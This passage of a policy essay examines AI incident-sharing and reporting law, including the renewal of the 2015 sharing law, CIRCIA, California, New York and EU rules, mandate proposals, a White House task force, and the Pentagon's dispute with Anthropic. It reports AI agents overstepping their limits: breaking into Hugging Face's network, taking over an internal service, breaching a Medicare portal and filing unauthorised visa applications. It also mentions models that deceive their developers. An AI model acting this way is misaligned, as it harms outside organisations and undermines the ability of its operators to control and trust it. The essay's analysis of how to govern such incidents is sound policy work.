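The wording "critical infrastructure or artificial intelligence" would let labs qualify for the classified access without anyone designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector.

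Garbarino's new definitions would strengthen the case that the law protects sharing a flaw that lets someone take over an agent, and perhaps some jailbreaks. But he kept the link to security controls, which protect systems and data. It would still be doubtful whether the law covers a trick that only gets harmful biological advice from a chatbot, and the law still wouldn't cover the biological test result. His changes don't mention distillation. If Congress wants labs to share those things under the same protections, it needs to name them.

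### Senator Paul's objection

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has promised to block any renewal of the sharing law unless it stops CISA from countering online disinformation. He sees that work as a threat to free speech. The law and the agency have the same initials, but The Record points out that they have no direct link, since Congress created the agency in 2018.

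Paul has a legitimate concern about the agency, because officials who tell websites which posts are false can put pressure on lawful speech. That concern has little to do with the sharing law, whose definition of a threat already excludes actions protected by the First Amendment. But a bill that many companies want gives him more leverage than a separate bill about the agency would.

If he got the ban he wants, its effect on labs would depend on the wording. A ban on asking websites to remove political posts would hardly affect them, but a broad ban on any work against false information might make CISA hesitate to warn companies about fake login pages or AI-generated messages that imitate their executives.

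House Republicans left his language out of the WIMWIG Act. In April 2025 Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed a ten-year extension with no other changes, The Record reported. That would give labs certainty about sharing network addresses and software flaws sooner than a long argument over AI definitions would, but it would leave the doubtful cases unresolved.

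### The December deadline

As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed a long-term renewal. The Senate's draft of the defence bill had no matching extension when the House passed its version, and a July vote to begin debate on the Senate bill had failed 50 to 46. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the leaders of the armed services committees to keep Section 1706 in the final compromise. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* reported that the previous year's compromise left the renewal out, so the final bill might omit it again.

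The midterm elections have made the timing harder to predict. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes Democrats as poised to take control of both chambers, and the defence bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated. If Democrats won the Senate, Paul would lose his chairmanship in January, which could make a long renewal easier next year. But the law expires three weeks before he would step down, so Congress may well attach another short extension to a funding bill.

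If Congress misses the deadline, information that companies shared before then will stay protected. Labs could keep exchanging warnings under their contracts, and the 2014 antitrust statement would still offer some reassurance. But they would have more reason to worry about privacy law. A 1986 federal statute limits when communications companies can disclose their customers' messages, and it may apply to some chatbot conversations. The sharing law overrides that statute for threat indicators. Without the override, a lab's lawyers might want days to review a warning that another lab needs within hours.

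## Voluntary sharing and required reporting

The 2015 sharing law makes it safer for companies to send some warnings but doesn't require them to send any. A lab may still keep quiet if sharing what it has found would lose it customers or lead to a lawsuit, even when a rival or a hospital badly needs the information. Reporting laws require companies to disclose certain events, and several of these laws apply to AI labs now or will soon.

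### An illustration of why labs withhold

Suppose two rival labs, A and B, each know something about an attacker that the other doesn't. The numbers here are invented. A warning is worth 5 to the lab that receives it. Sending one costs the sender 6, because customers may sue, regulators may ask questions and the rival learns something about its defences. If the law protects the sender from most of those consequences, the cost falls to 1. Lab A's result depends on what both labs do:

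| What the labs do | A's result without protection | A's result with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | −1 | 4 |
| Only B shares | 5 | 5 |
| Only A shares | −6 | −1 |
| Neither shares | 0 | 0 |

In a single exchange, A does better by withholding whatever B does. If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and at most 4 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding too, while sharing loses it 1 with legal protection or 6 without. B faces the same choice, so neither sends a warning. With legal protection, each lab would have gained 4 if both had shared. Without it, each would have been slightly worse off than if both had withheld.

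Suppose the labs belong to a group that excludes members who don't share. A lab that doesn't share loses the other's warning, worth 5, and ends up with 0. A lab that shares gets 5 minus the harm it suffers from sharing, which comes to 4 with legal protection and −1 without it. The threat of exclusion therefore works only if the law protects the lab that shares.

A government could instead require the warning and fine labs that withhold it. If officials catch one in five of those labs, a lab that withholds pays 20 percent of the fine on average. With legal protection, withholding saves the lab 1, so the fine must exceed 5 (1 divided by 0.2) to deter withholding. Without protection, withholding saves 6, so the fine must exceed 30. People who want mandates therefore have a good reason to support legal protection too, because it lowers the fine needed.

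The model includes only the two labs. Hugging Face or a hospital may need a warning more than any rival does, so sharing could be well worth it for society even when the lab loses 6 by doing so. The model also assumes that all warnings are equally useful, although a lab that fears a fine can send a vague report that satisfies the law but helps nobody. Real labs care about their reputations and employ people who might go to the press. They differ in size, and a leading lab that knows more than its rivals has less to fear from exclusion.

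The legal risk of sharing also depends on the information. An intruder's network address is close to the kind of information that the sharing law protects companies for disclosing. A lab takes on much more risk if it describes how its own agent broke into another company, because the law doesn't cover liability for the break-in.

Labs have similar reasons to neglect planning for emergencies. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the benefits of preparing are spread across society, while the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby staff. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would say in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. Good plans could help a company win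 government contracts, and a company that failed to act on its plan could forfeit a bond. A lab might find it easier to promise prompt warnings before it has an embarrassing incident to report.

### What CIRCIA would require

Congress has already chosen to require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024 to carry out CIRCIA, a company would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It would also have to send further reports as it learned more. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

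To be reportable, an incident would have to be substantial and actually jeopardize a system or its information "without lawful authority". National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists four things that could make an incident substantial: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety; a significant disruption to operations; or a significant compromise of a third party.

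The theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly qualify for required reporting, because the lab would have lost the confidentiality of its most valuable information. Distillation through ordinary accounts probably would not, since the customer had permission to use the system. The case for reporting distillation would be stronger if it were done through stolen accounts.

The duty falls on the company that suffers the incident. The rule was written for intruders and gives little guidance on a company whose own software breaks in. If it had applied in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in to its network. OpenAI would have had to consider what its agents did on its own computers, where they took control of an internal software service. Its lawyers could have argued over whether a company's own agent acts without lawful authority on that company's computers.

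If CISA believed a company had failed to report an incident, it could demand information and then issue a subpoena. Companies would also have to keep records of an incident for two years, according to *US*, a feature on the rule in Infosecurity Magazine (Poireault, 2026). In return, the statute protects the reports. Officials must withhold them from public-records requests, regulators generally can't use them to punish the company, and nobody can sue a company merely for filing one. This combination resembles the cheaper mandate in the illustration, although the main threat is a subpoena and a court order instead of a fine.

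Some companies already have to report the same events under other rules. Defence contractors that handle classified work must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and listed companies must tell investors within four days of deciding that an incident is material, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Under CIRCIA, a report to another federal agency could count as the required report if that agency had an agreement with CISA. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

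Labs do not yet have to report anything under CIRCIA. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 target for a final rule and a later target of September 2026, then sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In the meantime, CISA has added questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to its existing incident form. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review.

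### Whether CIRCIA already reaches the labs

The proposal would cover any company in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business. It would also cover a smaller company that meets one of the criteria CISA wrote for particular sectors, even if the company is outside that sector.

The large labs probably meet the size test as members of the information technology sector. Mondaq notes that the department's 2016 plan for that sector includes businesses that produce software, IT systems and services, which describes selling access to a model reasonably well. CISA also proposed four criteria for information technology that apply regardless of size:

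- providing IT services to the federal government
- selling critical software that infrastructure operators use widely
- making the equipment that controls industrial machinery
- running parts of the internet's naming system

A lab with federal contracts could meet the first criterion. The second might cover a lab whose models are built into software used by many hospitals or utilities, depending on how CISA defines critical software in the final rule.

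It is less clear how the proposal applies to data centres. According to Mondaq, the proposal mentions them only in its definition of companies that manage other organisations' IT, although a July 2025 executive order called AI data centres essential to national security. A lab that rents computing from a cloud company therefore cannot be sure that the cloud company will file a report on its behalf.

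Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would remove some doubt about whether CISA's reporting rule covers the large labs, but it would probably not give them a new duty. It might not automatically bring other companies under the rule either, because Congress tied CIRCIA to the sectors in Obama's 2013 directive. CISA would probably have to amend the rule to add criteria for AI.

That amendment could matter more than the designation. CISA might, for example, cover any company that holds the weights of a model above a certain level of hacking ability, even a small lab with few customers. But CISA could do this without an AI sector by adding a criterion for information technology.

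### Reporting laws for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have laws that impose reporting duties specifically on AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

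| | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from loss of control or tampering with weights, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Broadly the same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights |
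| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
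| Security breaches | Theft of weights, but only if it leads to death or injury | Broadly the same as California | Serious breaches, including theft of weights, within 5 days under the code |

The code of practice is voluntary and helps developers show they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign it must still report serious incidents, but can propose another way to meet that duty.

The American state laws do not clearly cover the theft that most worries the labs. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly, the theft might cause no deaths for years, and the lab would have no clear duty to report it to California or New York. CIRCIA would probably require the lab to report the same theft to CISA within 72 hours.

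OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fits the state laws poorly too. In California, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and the attack fell far short of that. A regulator would have to argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of such a catastrophe. Under the EU code, a serious cyberattack involving a model can count even if no one dies, but a lab could still object that the Act doesn't cover a prototype it never offered in Europe.

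The penalties differ even more than the triggers. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If such a company had a 20 percent chance of being caught, a $1 million fine would cost it $200,000 on average, probably less than its lawyers would charge to handle one serious incident. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million, or $120 million on average at the same odds. A regulator would rarely impose the maximum, but the difference could still affect a company's financial decisions.

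### The case for leaving sharing voluntary

Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that it produces more candid reports. An engineer who voluntarily warns a colleague at another lab can describe a hunch, a near miss or an embarrassing mistake. If the warning is mandatory, lawyers will read it first and may remove anything the law doesn't require. The details they remove, such as why staff ignored an alert, could be the most useful part.

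But labs haven't been very candid about the incidents that embarrass them most. OpenAI could have told Australia about the Medicare portal in August but waited until September.

Required reporting may also be slower than informal sharing. Security staff can send a suspicious address to another lab within minutes, while a company with a legal duty to report may first spend a day deciding whether the event qualifies. This delay is a good reason not to rely mainly on official reports to stop a live attack, but a weaker reason to oppose a deadline, because a company can share information informally first and report at any time within the 72 hours.

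Trust is a better argument for voluntary sharing. A lab that confides in an agency wants to know that the agency won't punish it, but a mandate needs some form of punishment. American aviation avoids this problem by using two separate systems. Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar arrangement for AI could require labs to report break-ins and thefts, and let them share near misses voluntarily through a body like the Frontier Model Forum. This would also address the Forum's concern that telling an official about a near miss might trigger a formal duty.

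However, trust among six labs does little to protect anyone outside the group. A water utility, for example, has never had a chance to build a relationship with OpenAI and has nothing to offer in exchange for a warning. Its best protection may be a reporting requirement, which doesn't depend on the labs' goodwill.

### The case for mandates

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary sharing with the government to prove insufficient. A central reason is that openness is likely to hurt labs more as models become more capable, since a lab with a more dangerous model has more to hide from rivals and more to fear from regulators. They also argue that companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage the risks of such models for the country.

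CNAS wanted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and CAISI to prepare a mandate for information sharing and dangerous-capability tests, in case voluntary arrangements failed. It also asked Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. This would make a mandate easier to enforce, because employees often know about incidents that officials would never find by themselves. In the illustration's case without legal protection, raising the chance of detection from 20 to 50 percent would cut the necessary fine from 30 to 12.

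Officials could reply that companies might see a plan for a mandate as a threat and share less. CNAS reasonably answers that without a plan, a disaster might lead to a much harsher law, passed in a hurry. It compares this danger to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set back nuclear power for decades.

The CNAS report came out before the incidents of 2026. The labs were slow to disclose those incidents, which is good evidence that voluntary disclosure fails when a lab causes the incident itself. It is weaker evidence about whether labs would share an outside attacker's methods, because there the labs' interests are much closer to everyone else's.

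A more demanding proposal comes from Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Ortega works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The regime would work like this:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable danger.
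2. The developer treats any event that weakens a claim in the case as an incident.
3. It notifies a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most.
4. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is necessary.
5. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the relevant documents.
6. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety.

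For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. If an amateur then used the model to write a working attack, the developer would have to report it even if the attack hurt nobody. This would capture near misses that California's law doesn't cover, and officials could act before a serious attacker tried the same thing.

Ortega defends each step by comparing it with American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents. He argues that failures in any of these fields could, in the worst case, kill thousands of people within months, and that the same may soon be true of AI. The comparison supports rapid reporting and outside investigation. It supports the definition of an incident less well, because a nuclear operator knows far more about how a reactor can fail than a lab knows about how a model can.

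A developer would also write the document that determines what it must report. A lab that made a few vague claims would have few incidents to report, while a careful lab that made many precise claims might have to report every new jailbreak. The agency would need to require a minimum set of claims and be able to reject a weak case.

The proposal also covers models only after public release, which would leave out the unreleased prototype in the July attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use as well. A mandate written now should cover internal use.

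Ortega's last step goes well beyond reporting, since an agency that can order every lab to change its procedures is a regulator. Congress could require the 24-hour notice without granting that power. The government would then get faster warnings, but no assurance that other labs would fix the same weakness.

### RAND's four models

Reporting is one part of a wider choice about how to get labs to take security seriously. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that the regimes worked less well when any of four elements was weak: a capable leading body, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. They then compared four models for AI:

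| Model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a new institute in the Commerce Department that can inspect, fine and suspend developers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Labs must pass a security review to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium certifies labs that meet common standards | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
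| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies and labs cooperate on standards, intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, since nobody has applied any of these models to frontier labs. The first three models include incident reporting, and the first adds quarterly risk reports and whistleblower protection. The fourth relies on voluntary sharing and is closest to what the United States had in 2025.

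Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend on how dangerous frontier AI could become and whether the market gives labs enough reason to protect it. If decision-makers expect catastrophic harm, strict government standards may be justified, while a more moderate view of the risk favours lighter arrangements. Mitch and colleagues consider enforced standards the most likely to stop foreign states, because the regulator could require expensive defences that no customer demands.

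Enforced standards would need an act of Congress and an agency with enough skilled inspectors. The chemical security programme had both until its authority lapsed in 2023, so even a mandatory programme can end if a bill to renew it stalls.

Federal purchasing is the easiest of the three compliance regimes to start, because the government can write conditions into its own contracts. A reporting duty would fit well among those conditions, and a lab that failed to report could lose its authorisation. But a lab with no federal customers could ignore the duty, and the government might hesitate to cut off a lab whose model the armed forces already used. An advantage of industry certification is that engineers who know the models would write the standards. The main penalty is losing the certificate, which would matter only if customers or insurers required one.

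These models can also be combined. Congress could require labs to report only stolen weights and break-ins by their own agents, while officials used contracts to demand stronger defences and labs kept sharing reports of near misses voluntarily. This would burden labs much less than the full government-enforced model, and would cover the information they have the strongest reasons to withhold.

### The White House task force

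The Trump administration has used both threats and incentives to get labs to report. At its first meeting, on 15 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force promised to develop ways for labs to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House account mentioned no new laws or rules, but the task force warned labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

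Two days later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, went further, saying that incident reporting was a central priority and that mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As an example of why, he cited tests between May and August in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website.

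None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU would clearly require a lab to report the visa applications, which don't appear to have hurt anyone. A federal standard for such incidents would need a much lower threshold, perhaps any unauthorised action by an agent on someone else's system. Labs could comply by sending a short notice to the system's owner and a copy to CISA, without writing a full report every time.

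According to The Standard, the Pentagon's Emil Michael described progress at the task force's 12 November meeting on the national reporting standards, which would also cover sharing cybersecurity information. The public account of the meeting does not specify what would trigger a report, when it would be due, who would receive it or what penalties would apply. Those details will determine whether the standards add anything to existing laws. A federal standard could replace some of the state reports, because California's law lets its emergency office accept comparable federal requirements.

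Accounts of the meeting differ on who should get legal relief. Two describe relief for victims: Reuters describes options to let infrastructure operators disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fearing legal consequences, and Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the task force urged regulators not to take action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. An article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relays a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed official described limits on liability for the next 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies themselves to report serious incidents.

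A hospital that loses patient records to an AI-driven attack may have done everything a regulator could reasonably expect, but the lab whose agent carried out the attack had a chance to prevent it. Broad relief from liability would weaken the lab's reason to monitor its agents. A better rule would protect the report itself but leave the lab liable for the damage. Officials could still reduce the penalty for a lab that reported within a day or two.

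Agencies could offer that discount without Congress, since they decide when to bring their own cases. They couldn't stop a customer or a hacked company from suing, so a lab's lawyers would still have reason to be careful about what the lab put in writing.

On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The published milestones included no date for incident reporting. The task force's recommendations to the President are due at the beginning of February.

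## What close cooperation could cost

The reporting the White House task force wants would bring labs and officials into closer contact, which can harm the public and sometimes the labs. Some of that risk comes with any cooperation, and some depends on the rules Congress and the agencies write.

| Objection | What any arrangement would cost | What better rules could reduce | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
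| Weak oversight | Some facts must stay secret until someone fixes the problem | Officials going easy on companies that confide in them | Separate staff for confidential reports and enforcement, with a date for publication |
| Government leverage | The state is still a powerful customer | Officials using shared information in unrelated disputes | A legal ban on such uses that courts can enforce |
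| Loss of privacy | Labs must examine some conversations to find attackers | Innocent people's conversations reaching police or spies | No text of conversations without a warrant or an emergency |
| Harm to smaller rivals | Some secrets can go only to people with clearances | Big labs getting ordinary warnings first | An unclassified warning to every affected developer at the same time |
| Pooled secrets | Every extra copy is something else to steal | Large collections of old reports | Separate storage and early deletion |

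### Gentle oversight and secret reports

An agency that relies on companies to volunteer information has a reason not to anger them. If it punishes a lab for a weakness that the lab disclosed in confidence, other labs will probably disclose less. The public can't easily tell whether the agency has become too lenient, because the laws that encourage companies to share information also keep much of it out of public records.

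Something like this happened in aviation. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), through a voluntary disclosure programme, that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. The FAA's supervising inspector let the airline keep flying planes it had not yet checked. Two of his colleagues took the case to Congress. In 2008 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed an overly close relationship between the airline and the FAA office supervising it.

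The programme got the airline to come forward, but it failed because the official who received the disclosure was also responsible for grounding the planes.

NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots doesn't have that conflict. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, then put many of the reports in a public database so that others can learn from the mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, so the FAA can still act on serious cases.

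Labs could copy only part of this, because there are so few of them that removing a company's name does little to hide its identity. Individual engineers would be easier to protect, since the labs employ thousands of people. Engineers could report near misses to a body outside CISA and the Pentagon. That body would publish the lessons once the lab had fixed the problem.

There should also be a limit on how long officials can keep an incident quiet. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, an Australian official planned to ask the company not to disclose the breach without his agency's consent. With a fixed publication date, which officials could postpone only by persuading an independent reviewer, such arrangements would be temporary.

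### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

When a lab shares security information with the government, the recipient is also a customer, an investigator and sometimes an opponent. Officials could use that information, or threaten to withdraw their help, to win an unrelated dispute. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was Anthropic's customer and its opponent at the same time.

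Relations between Anthropic and the department had been good. The department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

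On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its models without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use, although the second implied that the government could not do without it. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

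Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote down its reasons afterwards in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could alter its models and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

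Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways on two versions of the label. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Michael then posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He could say this because the department had also applied the label under a second law.

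On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second label by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other law covers "any person", whatever their intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks.

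The two courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, while the appeals court found that the company's refusal to accept a contract term prompted the order under review. The department can keep Claude out of its own contracts for now, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed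 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### What it means for sharing

The dispute shows how a company's words in one setting can hurt it in another. Michael's case relied partly on an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor about a military operation, even though Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Michael also described an offer to consider exceptions to the two restrictions, if the department called first, as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. Neither ruling depended on a confidential threat report, so the dispute doesn't prove that officials would misuse one.

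The appeals court cited Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and labs' lawyers will probably notice. Government testers need to know how a model refuses dangerous requests and when it fails to. After the ruling, a lab that answers them frankly could also help officials argue that its model is too unreliable for military use.

The department has a serious argument about risk. *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the department's appeals brief attributed the designation to the opacity and fast pace of AI development and to a breakdown in trust. But every frontier model is opaque, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than other such models, so the difference was trust. If a lab's legal position depends on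 whether officials trust it, the lab has a reason to hide bad news from them.

The dispute also disrupted other work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, sent the company stop-work orders in early March. It is unclear from Lin's ruling whether the orders covered those tests.

Supporters of cooperation can reasonably reply that keeping quiet would not have protected Anthropic. The department's leverage came from its contracts and procurement law, and it would have had both even if the company had never sent CISA a warning. Cooperation also survived the dispute. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and news reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

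Critical infrastructure status might slightly increase the government's leverage over labs. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defence already includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a future Secretary could cite the status as evidence that the country needs a lab's models. Some supporters of the status nevertheless opposed the Pentagon's supply chain risk label for Anthropic. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the group's vice president, Morgan Plummer, objected that Congress had meant such powers for foreign adversaries, not for American companies that build safeguards.

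R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* points out that the Pentagon said it had no intention of crossing either of Anthropic's two lines. The dispute began over whether a contract would hold the Pentagon to that. Labs should likewise want written limits on how officials use the security information that labs share. The 2015 sharing law restricts the use of this information in regulating a company's lawful activities, but that may not cover a decision about whom to buy from. Congress could extend the restriction to purchasing decisions, supply chain labels and export controls.

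It would also have to set out what happens when officials break the rules. The appeals court held that the department had skipped mandatory procedures before applying its label, but excused this as harmless. A lab could reasonably ask for a law that voids any decision made without the required procedures.

Reports should also go first to an office that doesn't buy the labs' models. Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is now vice chair of the task force writing national reporting standards.

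None of this would take away the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic hasn't asked for that right to be removed. Its lawyer told the judges that the department could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Users' conversations in threat reports

A lab that looks for attackers among its customers has to examine conversations, and most of the people it examines are innocent. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 million people use a model and 100 of them are planning cyberattacks. A filter catches 99 of the attackers and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000. That is about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 1 percent of those flagged are attackers. If the lab sent all the flagged conversations to the government, it would mostly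 report students, novelists and security researchers.

Under the 2015 sharing law, CISA automatically forwards threat indicators received through its official process to several other departments, including the Justice Department, which contains the FBI, and the Pentagon, which contains the National Security Agency. Officials can then use the indicators to investigate the crimes listed in the law. Labs must remove unrelated personal details, but they can still include a prompt that describes an attack.

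If the Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers a chatbot, the provider generally can't voluntarily give the government the contents of users' messages, except in cases such as an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Police usually need a warrant to compel a company to hand over messages.

Closer cooperation makes it harder to tell a lab's own searches from government searches, which the Fourth Amendment restricts. The amendment doesn't stop a lab from searching its own logs for its own reasons, but courts can treat a company as an agent of the government if officials direct its search. If an FBI office sent a lab a weekly list of phrases to look for, for example, the lab's safety staff could in effect be carrying out police searches without warrants.

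Written rules may not be enough to prevent misuse. A court opinion released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a database that the government had collected for foreign intelligence. Agents had looked up protesters and about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. That database was much larger than any collection of AI threat reports is likely to be, but the searches show that agents may use information for purposes other than the one it was gathered for.

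Supporters can reply that failing to share security information also harms people's privacy, since a hacker who steals a hospital's records exposes far more people than a careful report does. Most warnings can be shared without including anyone's conversations.

By default, labs should therefore share the accounts, network addresses and methods involved, but withhold the text of conversations unless there is a warrant or an emergency. An employee should check each flagged case before the lab shares it. Agencies should record every search of the reports, delete old reports and publish how many they received. Labs would still have to read some innocent people's conversations, but much less of what they read would reach the government.

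Reports based on a lab's logs would also help the government learn about misuse by the public, but would tell the public little about the government's own misuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see the prompts that Defense Department staff give Claude. A monitoring tool scores those prompts for risk, but the company can't see the scores either. An inspector general with access to the department's records could report on misuse there.

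### Smaller, foreign and open-weight developers

Close cooperation is easier for large labs. A company that can wait 18 months for a clearance, as Anthropic did, probably has lawyers and a security department. A start-up with 20 employees may have neither, and it could run out of money before officials finish vetting it. If the government gives its best warnings only to cleared companies, it makes large labs safer than their smaller rivals and gives them another selling point.

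The government's opinion of a lab can affect whether customers use its models. After the attack on Anthropic's reputation in February, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts. One partner switched to a rival's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Official approval would probably attract customers, so a lab that advertised its place in a government partnership could win business from an equally secure company outside it.

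One fair reason to favour large labs is that they have more use for classified warnings, since they have the models that foreign spies most want to steal. But most information is as useful to small developers as to large ones. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in software that developers use to train models, a small developer needs to know as soon as OpenAI does. Free help may even matter more to the small company, which can't pay for its own threat analysts.

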